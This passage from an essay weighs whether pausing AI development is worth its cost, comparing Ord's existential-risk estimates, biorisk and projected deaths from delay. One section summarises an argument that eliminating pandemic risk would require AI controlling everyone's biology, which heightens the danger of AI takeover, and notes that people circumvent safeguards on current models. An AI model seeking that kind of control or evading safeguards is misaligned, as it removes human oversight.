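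A low natural extinction risk supports only part of premise 3. It does not support premise 2, which Nesov treats as a condition and which is an assumption in the calculation for 2100.

Premise 5 often comes from a different tradition. Matthew Barnett, a critic of pausing, reconstructs the usual reasoning in *The standard case for delaying AI*. It starts from what philosophers call astronomical waste, the idea that the future could contain so many lives that even slightly reducing the risk of losing it outweighs a long delay in reaching it. This makes *d* tiny in the formula, however many people die during the pause. Barnett suspects that many advocates' real motive is to preserve the human species, since a strict utilitarian would also count the welfare of AI systems that might replace humans.

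One critic reports that many pause advocates have told him a pause could be worthwhile even if billions of people died prematurely because medicine advanced more slowly. These advocates accept that waiting could do enormous harm, but believe the alternative would be worse.

### How common is the natural-risk argument?

Nesov is the only one of these advocates who argues directly from a tiny background risk to a pause of many decades, and he doesn't mention asteroids, volcanoes or humanity's survival record. The campaigners who reach a wider public argue from the danger of AI. Critics who attribute the natural-risk argument to the pause movement as a whole are adding a premise that its best-known texts don't include.

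The other side can also cite the record of survival. Barnett puts the chance that intelligent life on Earth goes extinct this century at around 1%, partly because complex life has proved resilient for hundreds of millions of years. His figure covers intelligent life in general, so it could stay low even if AI replaced humans. He considers 1% very low, but it is a hundred times Ord's estimate of the total natural risk for a century.

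Over a long enough delay, even natural risk is no longer negligible. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* links the demand for an open-ended moratorium to Ord's idea of a "long reflection", in which humanity would think carefully before starting irreversible projects such as AGI. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested that this period might last a million years. At Ord's estimated rate of natural risk, the chance of an existential catastrophe over that time would be about 63%, unless people first learned to protect themselves against supervolcanoes and other natural hazards.

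Not everyone takes the premise about background risk for granted, even for much shorter delays. One participant wrote that anyone considering a delay of fifty years or more needs to know the chance of a nuclear war or lethal pandemic in that time, and asked whether it was 2% or 90%. A commenter on Häggström's blog put more weight on the benefits superintelligence might bring, and would accept a 1% risk of extinction for them and seriously consider a 20% risk. The reply was that the public should at least be asked first, and that even the 20% figure was wishful thinking if AI was built under anything like present conditions.

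## Does a low natural risk make a pause safe?

A low natural risk doesn't make a pause safe, because natural hazards are only a tiny part of the danger people would face during one. *Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for 200,000 years, but it has lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years and with genetic engineering for about 50, so its survival record can't show that a long pause is safe.

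Ord, who published the best-known estimate of natural risk, says in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that "current and future anthropogenic risks are where most of our efforts should be devoted".

### How large are the human-made risks?

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance that each human-made danger causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The table leaves out AI and converts his figures to shorter periods on the assumption that the hazard is the same every year.

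| Danger | Per century | Ten-year pause | Thirty-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| All of the above | About 9% | 0.9% | Nearly 3% |
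| All natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.003% |

On these figures, the human-made risk is about 900 times the natural one. Counting only natural hazards would put the risk of catastrophe during a ten-year pause at 0.001%, when the total is about 0.9%. If every such catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, a 0.001% risk would mean 80,000 expected deaths and a 0.9% risk about 72 million. Leaving out the human-made risk matters much less for the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause, during which that risk would be about 0.05%.

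Not all of these catastrophes would kill everyone. Ord also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia that nobody can escape. His natural estimate covers the same outcomes, so the factor of 900 compares the same kinds of risk. Ord says in *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 update to the book, that there is no known scientific pathway from a nuclear war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war would end civilisation for good. An advocate who cares only about extinction can therefore discount part of the 9%, though the estimates don't show how much.

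Well over half of the 9% comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists what he means by "other": dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. The post calls it surprising that he rates these dangers together as about 20 times as risky as nuclear war. Engineered pandemics make up more than a third of the total. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together contribute only 0.3 percentage points. Someone who rejected the other categories as speculation would put the risk over a ten-year pause at 0.03%, which is still 30 times the natural risk.

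Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If all of them were wrong in the same direction, the risk over ten years would be between about 0.3% and 3%. Even this range may be too narrow, according to the post. Ord also assumes that humanity will take the dangers seriously and do a good deal about them. He thinks the overall risk would be about twice as high if people carried on as they are. If the risks in the table also doubled, the risk over a ten-year pause would be about 2%.

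### Is the danger the same every year?

The table probably overstates the risk of a pause that starts soon, because much of Ord's total comes from technology that nobody has built yet. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he describes engineered pandemics and unaligned AI as risks that will appear "over the coming hundred years", and expects new risks to arise ever faster.

A participant in an online exchange about economic growth and existential risk made the same point. The other person had treated Ord's estimate of total risk for the century, including AI, as the hazard humanity faces now. The participant replied that most of that risk came from later developments, and suggested a present hazard of 1% per century for the sake of argument. At that rate, a ten-year pause would carry a risk of 0.1% and a thirty-year pause 0.3%.

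How much difference this makes depends on the length of the pause. Suppose the non-AI hazard was zero in 2020 and rises in a straight line, but still adds up to 9% by 2120. A ten-year pause starting in 2027 would then carry a risk of about 0.2%, instead of the 0.9% implied by a constant hazard. A thirty-year pause would carry about 1.2% instead of nearly 3%, because it would last into the more dangerous decades. The correction therefore supports a short pause soon more than it supports the long pause Yudkowsky wants.

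A rising hazard also weakens one objection to Ord's figures. A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that if engineered pandemics had a 3% chance of wiping out humanity, we should often see smaller ones that kill, say, 10% of people. Another participant replied that smaller engineered pandemics would appear only once effective genetic engineering was widespread, so their absence so far is not much evidence. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that the danger today is well below the century's average.

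In his 2024 update, Ord judged that climate change had become less likely to cause an existential catastrophe since he wrote the book. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered. The UN's climate panel had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme outcomes less likely.

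Ord thought the nuclear risk had gone up. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in two years. The MacArthur Foundation had also stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after providing about 45% of the field's money. But Ord's initial estimate of the risk from nuclear war was so low that even a tenfold increase would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the risk over a ten-year pause.

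The news on pandemics was mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, although most experts had expected the first to take at least two. But governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and scientists continued gain-of-function research, which makes existing pathogens deadlier or more transmissible.

### Could Ord's figures be far too high?

Some critics think Ord's figures are wrong by much more than a factor of three. One is the forum participant who put the annual chance of extinction at about 6 in a trillion from nuclear war, 3 in 100 trillion from supervolcanoes, and 2 in 100 trillion from asteroids and comets. Ord's figure for nuclear war is more than a million times higher, partly because he also counts outcomes other than extinction.

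The critic thinks even these numbers overstate the existential risk, because another intelligent species might evolve after humans died out. In the critic's model, this takes 132 million years on average, and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears in time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%. A new species wouldn't help the people who died, and it might not value anything humans value, though the prospect might console someone who cares only that intelligent life of some kind has a future.

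Even if the critic is right about nuclear war, asteroids and volcanoes, removing all three from Ord's table would lower the non-AI risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The critic also puts the risk from terrorist attacks at about 4 in a quadrillion a year, but that figure is a prior, an estimate made before considering specific evidence such as advances in biotechnology. To show that a long pause is safe, a sceptic has to address the risk from engineered pandemics.

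A long response to *The Precipice* does this by listing what would have to happen before an engineered pathogen could cause extinction:

1. A pathogen that deadly must be biologically possible.
2. Scientists must be able to engineer it.
3. Someone must want to make and release it, and succeed.
4. Quarantines and other public measures must fail everywhere.
5. Vaccines and treatments must fail too.

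The critic thinks each of these is unlikely. If about 7,000 survivors could rebuild the population, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to prevent recovery. The deadliest disease that spreads readily between humans, the Zaire strain of Ebola, kills about 90% of those it infects. Europe survived the Black Death, which killed up to half the population in places, and Mesoamerican societies continued after losing up to 90% of their people in the sixteenth century. A pathogen that kills quickly also gives its victims less time to infect others.

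The response criticises Ord's account of a 2012 experiment in which researchers altered bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. None of the six ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air died, but Ord's mention that the original strain killed an estimated 60% of infected people might suggest that the altered one would be as deadly. Changing one feature of a virus can weaken another, and nobody could be sure that a new pathogen would kill nearly everyone without testing it on many people, which would be hard to hide.

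If all five conditions had a 50% chance and were independent, the result would be 1 in 32, close to Ord's 1 in 30. At 20% each, it would be about 1 in 3,000, so modest disagreements about each condition can change the total about a hundredfold. But the conditions aren't independent. Someone skilled enough to make such a pathogen could also design it to evade vaccines and spread before symptoms appear, so the later conditions would be more likely once the earlier ones had been met. The argument is also much less reassuring about a permanent collapse than about extinction. A disease that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million survivors, who would have to rebuild civilisation.

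The critic's argument about motive is stronger, since few groups want to kill everyone. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* supports it with evidence that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. This is good evidence that knowing biology rarely leads to terrorism, but weaker evidence about a future in which one person could start a pandemic, because a single exception would then be enough. Both Ord and his critics cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to end the world, as proof that such groups exist.

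A simulation posted in June 2026 challenges the practice of ranking dangers by their estimated probability. When people make rough estimates of many threats, the one that ranks highest is often one they happened to overestimate. Under the simulation's assumptions, this effect inflates the top threat's estimated probability by a median factor of more than 50,000, though its author says the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower. The result depends heavily on how inaccurate the original estimates are. It also weakens the case for a pause more than the warning about waiting, because the top threat on Ord's list is AI. Dividing his AI estimate of 1 in 10 by 50,000 gives 1 in 500,000, a risk that hardly anyone would consider high enough to stop AI development.

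Surveys of experts and forecasters don't settle the question either. One analysis found that estimates of existential risk differ by many orders of magnitude, and that changing a survey's wording or method can shift the answers just as much, especially among the general public. People who were more accurate about near-term events didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so track records don't show whose estimates to trust. The analysis also found more disagreement about AI than about nuclear war.

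The ten-year figure of 0.9% is therefore only a rough guide. Someone could reasonably put the total at a tenth of that because the worst technologies don't exist yet, or lower still if they agree with the critics about pandemics. But these disputes don't justify using natural risk as a substitute for the total. Anyone who thinks human-made risk is as low as Ord's natural figure would have to show that he overestimated it by a factor of 900.

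### Would AI make the other risks smaller?

Opponents of a pause cite human-made risks as a reason to build AI. The most pessimistic version of this argument came from a blogger who summarized the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate. He estimated about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world, but a greater than 50% chance that, without AI, humanity would be dead or in steep social decline within a hundred years. He thought the most likely cause would be synthetic biology, and otherwise stagnation, authoritarian politics and falling birth rates.

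A constant hazard of 50% per century would mean a risk of about 7% over ten years and 19% over thirty, so a thirty-year pause would be almost as dangerous as he thought AI was. But he expected the hazard to start lower, because the other problems would take a few generations to become critical. He supported short, carefully designed pauses because they could make AI much safer without adding much danger of social collapse. His 50% is for steep decline, a much milder outcome than the existential catastrophes in Ord's 9%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. One reader called the passage very alarming and far more pessimistic than their own view, and wanted someone to investigate whether it was true.

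A commenter on LessWrong went further and said humanity was already on course for extinction from causes other than AI, because it faces problems that current science and engineering can't solve. The commenter thought a pause on AI would probably stop technical progress in general. Most of the proposals described earlier wouldn't necessarily do that, because they would leave existing models and narrow scientific systems in use.

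Bostrom makes the more careful claim that existential risk without superintelligence "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies emerge. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh gives a reason for this in remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He argues that modern economies may be better at producing dangerous capabilities than at building safeguards to control them. But AI is one of those capabilities, so his argument supports caution about AI as much as worry about other technologies.

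Bostrom also describes a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is living through a "time of perils". People can already invent things that could destroy them all, but they are still too poor to put much of their income into safety. Faster growth raises the risk at first, but it can improve the chance of long-run survival by getting humanity through the dangerous period sooner. If the model is right, slowing down could be a mistake even when progress makes each year more dangerous.

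### Would AI make them larger first?

The post *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) replies to this kind of argument, and its writer doesn't think the danger of pandemics justifies rushing. The writer accepts that synthetic biology is the biggest extinction risk after superintelligence, and that an aligned superintelligence could prevent an engineered plague, but expects AI to increase biological risks in the years before superintelligence arrives.

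According to the post, nobody in 2026 knows enough biology to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, however much they want to. Humanity will probably learn how within a hundred years. If AI compresses a century of science into ten years, someone could have that knowledge by 2036. Training AI models to refuse dangerous requests wouldn't prevent this, because the models would still advance biology in general, and there is no apparent way to do so while keeping people ignorant of the parts needed to engineer pathogens. Governments would also have much less time to respond.

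The post then argues that AI could eliminate the danger only by controlling what everyone does with biology. Minimizing biological risk would therefore mean moving as quickly as possible from AI that speeds up research to AI with that much control. But a quick transition leaves little time to work out how to align the AI, so the scenarios with the least danger from pathogens would also have the most danger of AI taking over.

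Bostrom agrees with part of this. He says that systems just short of artificial general intelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones, destabilise politics or raise the stakes between countries until they go to war. If the death rate changes sharply around that time, he thinks it is more likely to rise than fall, because even good new medicines need long trials before they reach most patients. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* likewise argues that rapid automation would make other dangers more likely and harder to handle. AlphaFold had raised the number of known protein structures from about 50,000 to 200 million, and in 2024 Ord worried that rapid progress in biology could create new risks faster than people could respond to them. He also expected language models to enable more people to engineer a pandemic.

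Several readers disputed the 2026 post. One said the post assumed that AI would speed up biology but not the institutions that manage it. The reader's counterexample was Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Defenders who get such a model slightly before attackers can repair the flaws first. Another commenter doubted that this applies to biology, where defenders have to protect people and perhaps whole ecosystems, and can't just send out a software update. A third proposed steering AI towards monitoring dangerous materials and detecting outbreaks, which might gain a lot of time without giving AI control of everything.

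The post's claim about present knowledge is also uncertain. The commenter who doubted the comparison with software guessed that for decades a state with a budget of about $100 million may have been able to make a world-ending pathogen, and that none has done so because none wants to. If so, AI matters mainly because it could give small groups the same ability. The commenter also guessed that the internet had already at least quadrupled the danger by helping would-be attackers find information, equipment and each other. The commenter accused people who already wanted to ban AI of using biological risk as a convenient argument, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

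Even if AI raises other risks before it lowers them, a pause can still increase the total risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the non-AI risk is 0.1% a year. Once AI development continues past today's level, the risk doubles to 0.2% a year for ten years, and then a successful superintelligence removes it. If humanity carries on now, the total non-AI risk is about 2%. If it pauses for ten years first, the total is about 3%, because the pause adds 1% and only postpones the dangerous decade.

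The pause breaks even if people use it to halve the danger of that later decade, bringing the total back to 2%. They would come out ahead if they did better than that, or if they reduced the risk during the pause itself. A permanent ban would avoid the dangerous decade, but the 0.1% a year would go on forever unless people found another way to lower it. (None of these totals includes the risk from the superintelligence itself, which is the main reason for pausing.)

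The example also shows why it matters when a pause begins. If AI has already doubled the hazard by the time developers stop, people face a 0.2% risk each year for as long as the pause lasts. A halt to training wouldn't take existing models away from anyone who misuses them. The 2026 post points out that people can get around the safeguards on current models, and that even if one company solved this, a competitor probably wouldn't. Someone who thinks today's models are already dangerous should add the risk from those models to the 0.9%. But a pause would also prevent developers from making more capable models, which could help attackers as well as defenders.

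Pausing AI would do little about dangers that already exist. The participant who suggested a present hazard of 1% per century attributed most of it to things like nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, and only a small part to current research. On those numbers, halting all economic growth would lower the hazard only from 1% to 0.8%. An AI pause is much narrower, so it would presumably lower the hazard by less.

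People could do a lot about pandemics without more advanced AI. Ord recommends sequencing all the genetic material in samples from patients, waste water or airports, which could reveal an unknown pathogen before anyone has symptoms. He also recommends better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light in shared buildings. These measures would work against natural and engineered diseases, and would reduce colds and flu in the meantime. A ten-year pause would be long enough to install much of this equipment, but recent experience isn't encouraging. After Covid, many people in biosecurity expected governments to spend heavily on preventing another pandemic and then lose interest, but according to Ord, Britain and the United States didn't spend heavily even at first.

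## Who argued that delay kills, and how did they count the dead?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the bluntest version of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), published seven months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths an AI could have prevented, had it not been stopped from existing, are "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described him as having influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and as a star guest at Schumer's AI forum the following week.

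Andreessen thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He wrote that AI could fix scores of common causes of death, such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in wartime. He didn't estimate how many lives AI would save or say when it would start saving them, so nobody can check his claim against mortality statistics. His three examples leave out heart disease, cancer and ageing, which other opponents of a pause most want superintelligence to cure.

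Slowing AI probably leads to deaths if AI would otherwise have saved anyone. But Andreessen wrote "any deceleration", ignoring the possibility that a delay makes AI safer. If engineers used six extra months to fix a medical system that would have killed patients, the delay could save more people than died because of it. His charge of murder is harder to defend, because murder normally means killing on purpose and people who want a pause are trying to prevent deaths. Andreessen may have had in mind that stopping a rescuer is arguably worse than failing to help. By that standard, though, developers who ignored warnings and released an AI that killed people would also be murderers.

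The magazine Merion West published a similar argument about using AI to achieve immortality. The writer credits the toilet with saving over a billion lives and reasons that impeding it would have caused over a billion untimely deaths. This treats a delay as a permanent ban. If people had started using toilets ten years later, the additional deaths would have been roughly the number toilets prevent in ten years, not the number they have ever prevented. The comparison also leaves out the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, since toilets posed no such risk.

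People were still making these arguments in 2026. In January, Andreessen's firm reposted a conversation about the manifesto, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023). In June, *The AI Debate* (Zimet, 2026) applied the claim that delay kills to humanity as a whole. Zimet accepts that more intelligence, artificial or not, poses serious threats, but calls stagnation "an even surer death knell". He expects humanity to die out soon unless it learns to protect itself against asteroids, exploding stars, the expansion of the sun and dangers it hasn't discovered yet. He points out that more than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, and that the animals an asteroid wiped out 66 million years ago had no technology to deflect it.

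Zimet also cites the physicist David Deutsch, who disagrees with Bostrom's picture of inventions as draws from an urn, the image Nesov used for AGI. Deutsch thinks every useful invention reduces the number of fatal ones left in the urn, because new knowledge gives people new ways to protect themselves.

The weak point in Zimet's argument is the word "soon". At Ord's estimated rate, natural hazards would add a risk of only 0.003% over a thirty-year pause. Zimet himself says people have recently developed defences against asteroids, and they did so without superintelligence. He is more convincing about individuals. Until about 1900, life expectancy was around half what it is today, and many people died because nobody yet knew how to prevent famine and disease. That is a good reason to continue science as a whole, which few advocates of an AI pause want to stop. Zimet doesn't estimate how many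 people a pause would kill.

### The daily death count

Bostrom made the argument more carefully. Playing on the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He wrote that 170,000 people die every day on the path without superintelligence.

He cites no source for this figure, but it matches United Nations data. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) reproduces the UN's count of 62.39 million deaths in 2024. Dividing by 366 days gives 170,463 a day. The year's deaths were 0.76% of a population of about 8.2 billion. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) uses the same UN data and gives 63 million deaths for 2025.

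Bostrom's number is already slightly low. The UN projects that deaths will rise from about 174,000 a day in 2026 to 252,000 in 2050, mainly because the world's population is aging. It expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or above by the late 2050s, compared with 17% in 1995. Even in 2021, at the height of Covid, 69.7 million people died, only about a fifth more than in 2019.

But 170,000 a day includes deaths from every cause, so it is an upper limit on how many deaths AI could prevent. Each day of a pause would cause 170,000 deaths only if superintelligence would otherwise already exist and nobody would die once it did. Bostrom expects people to keep dying even after a successful launch, at about the rate of healthy people in their early twenties. At 0.07% a year, that would be about 16,000 deaths a day.

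His simplest model of when to launch also implies far more deaths than the UN projects. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Within ten years, 22% of people alive today would be dead, compared with about 8% under the UN's projections.

The difference arises because the world's population is young. The median age is a little over thirty, and in 2025 there were more than twice as many births as deaths. Most people have a low risk of dying now and a much higher risk later, so a model with a constant death rate makes a short pause look deadlier than it would be.

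### Would a ten-year delay kill a billion people?

In the discussion that followed his post on the standard case for delaying AI, Matthew Barnett wrote that setting back major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today. He wanted supporters of a pause to weigh those deaths, and objected to dismissing them for the sake of people in the distant future. He conceded that a short pause of known length might do some good if people spent it improving AI and it had no other drawbacks. But he didn't think extra time would necessarily make AI better, and he feared governments would need extensive surveillance and coercion to enforce a pause.

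Barnett didn't explain how he arrived at a billion. That figure is too high for a delay that starts causing deaths now. According to the UN's annual projections, about 0.67 billion people will die between 2025 and 2034. Even if AI could have prevented all of those deaths, a decade without it would account for only two-thirds of Barnett's figure.

The deaths caused by a pause may also come long after it starts. Suppose AI would have produced new treatments by 2035, and a ten-year pause delays them until 2045. The pause then causes the deaths they would have prevented between 2035 and 2044. The UN projects 0.79 billion deaths from all causes in those years, so if the treatments could have prevented half of them, the pause would have caused about 0.4 billion deaths.

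The number of deaths rises every year, and the first ten-year period with more than a billion deaths begins in 2054. Barnett's figure is therefore about right only if the treatments would otherwise have arrived in the 2050s or later and would have prevented nearly every death. With earlier or less effective treatments, the death toll from a ten-year delay would be in the hundreds of millions. That is still an enormous number of people, and the correction doesn't answer Barnett's complaint that pause supporters neglect them.

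### A table that overstated the deaths

In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, posted a table that he attributed to ChatGPT. It showed how many of the 8.23 billion people then alive would be dead after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years.

Habryka argued that the case for slowing AI is much weaker for anyone who cares only about people alive today. If AGI took more than fifty years to build, he reasoned, most of those people would die of ageing first, so rushing would be better for them if the chance of causing extinction was below 50%. Habryka himself supports slowing down. He thinks it unreasonable to ignore future people and puts the chance that deploying superintelligence would kill everyone well above 50%. He made the argument to be open about which assumptions his position depends on.

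Readers can check the table by adding up the UN's projected deaths for each year and subtracting the deaths of people born after 2025. *All countries*, a table from France's national institute for demographic studies (INED), gives a world infant mortality rate of 25.9 per 1,000 births in 2026. The UN projects 4.01 billion births from 2025 to 2054. At the 2026 rate, about 0.1 billion of those babies would die in their first year.

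| By the start of | Deaths in the table Habryka posted | All deaths since 2025, from UN projections | Deaths of people alive in 2025, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.65 billion (8%) | 0.67 billion | 0.64 billion (8%) |
| 2045 | 2.0 billion (25%) | 1.47 billion | 1.4 billion (17%) |
| 2055 | 4.0 billion (49%) | 2.38 billion | 2.3 billion (28%) |
| 2065 | 6.1 billion (74%) | 3.40 billion | 3.3 billion (40%) |
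| 2075 | 7.1 billion (86%) | 4.49 billion | 4.3 billion (53%) |

The recalculated figures are approximate. The deduction probably counts too many infant deaths, since infant mortality is likely to fall, but it leaves out people born after 2025 who will die as older children or adults. The omission is probably the larger error, especially after several decades, so the true numbers should be a little lower than those in the last column.

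The table Habryka posted is about right for the first ten years and badly wrong after that. It shows 4 billion of the people alive in 2025 dying by 2055. The UN projects only 2.38 billion deaths by then, even counting people born after 2025. To reach 4 billion, about 200 million people a year would have to die between 2045 and 2055, but the UN projects no more than 123 million deaths in any year this century.

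People's ages suggest that the figure of 49% of the population dead by 2055 is wrong. Half of the people alive in 2025 were younger than about 31, and will be younger than about 61 in 2055. For the figure to be right, nearly everyone in the older half would have to die by then, including people who were in their thirties in 2025.

Population totals provide another check. Visic's *Population Projections by Country to 2100* gives the UN's projection of 9.85 billion people in 2055. At most 4.01 billion of them will have been born since 2025, so at least 5.84 billion were already alive then. This means that no more than about 2.4 billion of the people alive in 2025 would die by 2055. This check also uses UN data, so it tests the arithmetic but not the projections.

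The correction matters a great deal for long pauses. In the posted table, half of the people alive in 2025 are dead by about 2055, but on the UN's figures this takes until the early 2070s. For someone who counts only those people and assumes that a successful AI would immediately stop all deaths, a thirty-year wait is as bad as a 49% risk of extinction now using the table, but a 28% risk using the UN's figures. A ten-year wait is as bad as an 8% risk with either set of figures.

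The mistake weakened Habryka's own case by making waiting look worse. His claim that most people alive today would be dead after fifty years is still true on the corrected figures, but by a small margin.

### The critics' replies

Critics answered Andreessen almost immediately. A Fortune writer (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and a critic at 404 Media accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man. The Fortune writer conceded that a few people are wholly negative about AI, citing Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who saw no positive use for generative AI.

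Some politicians would also restrict AI that might save lives. According to Zimet, Senator Josh Hawley has advocated banning self-driving cars to protect drivers' jobs. If those cars are safer than human drivers, a ban would cause the kind of deaths Andreessen had in mind. But banning self-driving cars is a very different policy from pausing the most capable general models.

Most pause proposals exempt narrow AI. This is a good reply to Andreessen's example of car crashes, because a company can improve a self-driving car without building superintelligence. It is a much weaker reply to Bostrom, because he hopes for cures that only a superintelligence might discover, and a pause would delay those even with the exemptions.

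One participant in the discussion with Habryka suggested that developers could wait about ten years before building wildly superhuman AI and meanwhile use closely controlled systems about as good as the best human experts or slightly worse. The participant thought these systems might prevent or postpone many deaths during the delay. If so, far fewer people would die because of the delay than because of a halt at today's level of AI. Stricter proposals, such as the Sanders–Casar bill, would rule out this approach.

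Another participant questioned whether AI is the best way to save these people. The participant estimated that the AI industry spends about $200 billion a year on research, while far less than $10 billion goes to longevity research, and argued that moving the money to longevity would save lives with almost no risk of extinction. Habryka guessed that investing in AGI would still do more for longevity, because humanity isn't good at turning money into medical progress on demand. Neither offered evidence. AI investors wouldn't necessarily put their money into medicine during a pause, so someone would have to decide separately to fund the longevity research.

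The Fortune writer also asked about the lives that AI could end. INED puts the world's population at 8.3 billion in 2026, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone means 83 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from all causes in sixteen months. At Ord's estimate of 10%, expected deaths are 830 million, roughly the number of people who will die in the next twelve years. Andreessen mentions only the deaths from slowing down when he accuses people of murder. Bostrom's argument is much stronger because he also counts the deaths that AI could cause.

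Someone suggested to Habryka that the risk from AI would vastly outweigh the lives saved by medicine, even if extinction counted as just 8 billion deaths. He replied that this was far from obvious. If the pause is long enough, most of those 8 billion people die anyway. The comparison can therefore include only the AI risk and the ordinary deaths that a pause would change.

Both sides of the comparison also have to include the same people. Someone who counts babies born during a thirty-year pause among the pause's victims should count all 9.85 billion people expected to be alive in 2055 as victims of an extinction that year. A participant in the discussion thought few people would count only those already alive when the decision was made. Habryka's table and Bostrom's model both use that narrower group.

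## How many of those deaths could advanced AI prevent, and how soon?

A one-year pause would cause fewer deaths than occur in a year, because it would cause only those that the delayed treatments would have prevented. That number depends on what share of all deaths new treatments could prevent, how many patients they would reach, and how long the pause would delay them.

A pause would usually delay treatments by less than its own length, because medical research continues without the paused AI. Suppose that AI would make research *k* times as fast as today, and that other tools make it *j* times as fast as today during the pause. A one-year pause then loses *k* − *j* years of progress at today's pace. Once the AI arrives, researchers need (*k* − *j*)/*k* years to make that up, so each treatment comes 1 − *j*/*k* years late. If the AI would have made research ten times as fast and nothing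 replaces it, the delay is 0.9 years. If the AI would have doubled the speed and other tools supply half that gain, the delay is three months.

The table shows the calculation for a one-year pause, using low and high values. All inputs except the UN's projection of deaths are invented for illustration.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year from all causes, 2035–2044 | 79 million | 79 million |
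| Share that new treatments could prevent | 20% | 80% |
| Share of those patients whom the treatments reach | 40% | 90% |
| Speed of research with the paused AI | 2 times today's | 10 times today's |
| Speed of research during the pause | 1.5 times today's | Same as today's |
| Delay to treatments | 3 months | 11 months |
| Lag from discovery to patients | 12 years | 2 years |
| **Deaths caused by the pause** | **1.6 million** | **51 million** |

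The results are 2% and 65% of a year's deaths. Both apply only if the AI does no catastrophic harm. Using Ord's estimate of a 10% risk of AI catastrophe, they would fall by a tenth.

The lag from discovery to patients doesn't affect these totals. If a treatment takes twelve years to reach patients with or without a pause, a pause delays it by as much as it would with no lag, and the resulting deaths happen twelve years later. But a long lag does matter to people alive today. More of them will die before the treatments reach patients, whatever anyone decides, so fewer can gain from hurrying.

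### Amodei's forecast

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the best-known case for values near the high end. In it, Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He meant AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The 5 to 10 years begin when such AI exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026.

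He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks better researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

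The CRISPR example shows that a valuable idea can go unused for decades. It is weaker evidence that a cleverer researcher would have recognized the idea's value, because it was then one of many curious facts about bacteria, most of which led nowhere. An AI might still have to test hundreds of such ideas in the laboratory to find the good one.

Amodei accepts that laboratory work limits the speed-up. Cells grow at a fixed rate, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought he was too cautious, because he seemed to assume that AI would stay only a bit smarter than the best humans for the whole 5 to 10 years. Amodei partly answers this in a footnote to his essay, where he expects AI to build better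 AI but thinks each further gain in intelligence will help less than the last.

His forecasts for particular diseases imply that a very high share of deaths could be prevented. He expects nearly all natural infections to be reliably preventable and treatable, Alzheimer's to be preventable, and cancer cases and deaths to fall by 95% or more. He also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years. He says that he used no rigorous method to make the list and that its details will almost certainly be wrong.

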